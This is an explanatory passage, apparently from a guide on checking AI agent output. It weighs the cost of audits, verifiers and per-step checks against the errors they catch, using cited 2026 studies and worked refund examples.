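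Even if an audit finds no mistakes, the true error rate may still be too high. If a company issues 1,000 refunds a month, an error rate of 3% means 30 wrong refunds. Lowering the upper bound on the error rate to 0.1% would take about 3,000 audited jobs without a mistake, so it makes more sense to have a person review every unusually large refund. The company also needs to audit a new sample after changing the agent or the checks.

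### When checks cost more than they save

Layers of checks can cost more than the mistakes they prevent. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects of adding a planner and a verifier to agents built on two small models. On τ-bench, the agents used 2.0–2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that determine the cost of running a model. Their success rates changed by between −3.4 and +2.6 percentage points. The planner accounts for part of the extra cost. The agents seldom found an acceptable alternative after a rejection.

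Model-based citation checks cost about 100 times as much as rule-based ones. According to *HALLMARK*, the test of reference checkers described in the first section, the extra cost is worthwhile mainly when bad references are common or a person will filter out the false alarms. A check also has to cover the stage where errors arise. According to *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), even a perfect check on the material an agent receives has limited value if the agent introduces most of the errors itself.

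Checks are much more valuable in long tasks, where errors compound. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) considers an agent that retries each step until a perfect check accepts it. If a step fails with probability $\varepsilon$ and a check costs $c$ times as much as a step, a task of $n$ steps costs on average

$$\frac{n(1+c)}{1-\varepsilon}$$

If a task has 100 steps, each step fails 10% of the time and each check takes a fifth as much work as a step, then checking every step and redoing the rejected ones takes as much work as 133 steps. Without checks, the total is 100, but the agent almost never succeeds. If the checks also reject 10% of correct steps, the total rises to 148. Checking early can reduce the total work. *Opt-Verifier* (2026), a system that turns written problems into mathematical models, checks each model before writing code for it and uses less computation overall.

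For the 1,000 jobs in the table above, suppose the second check runs on the 720 that passed the first, at 10 cents per job, and every rejection costs 5 dollars to sort out. If the misses are independent, the second check pays for itself when an undetected mistake costs more than about 11 dollars. If the checks share the blind spot, the threshold rises to about 20 dollars. An audit of 200 accepted jobs can help the company tell which case applies. The company should expect to find about 9 mistakes if the misses are independent and about 20 if the checks share the blind spot.
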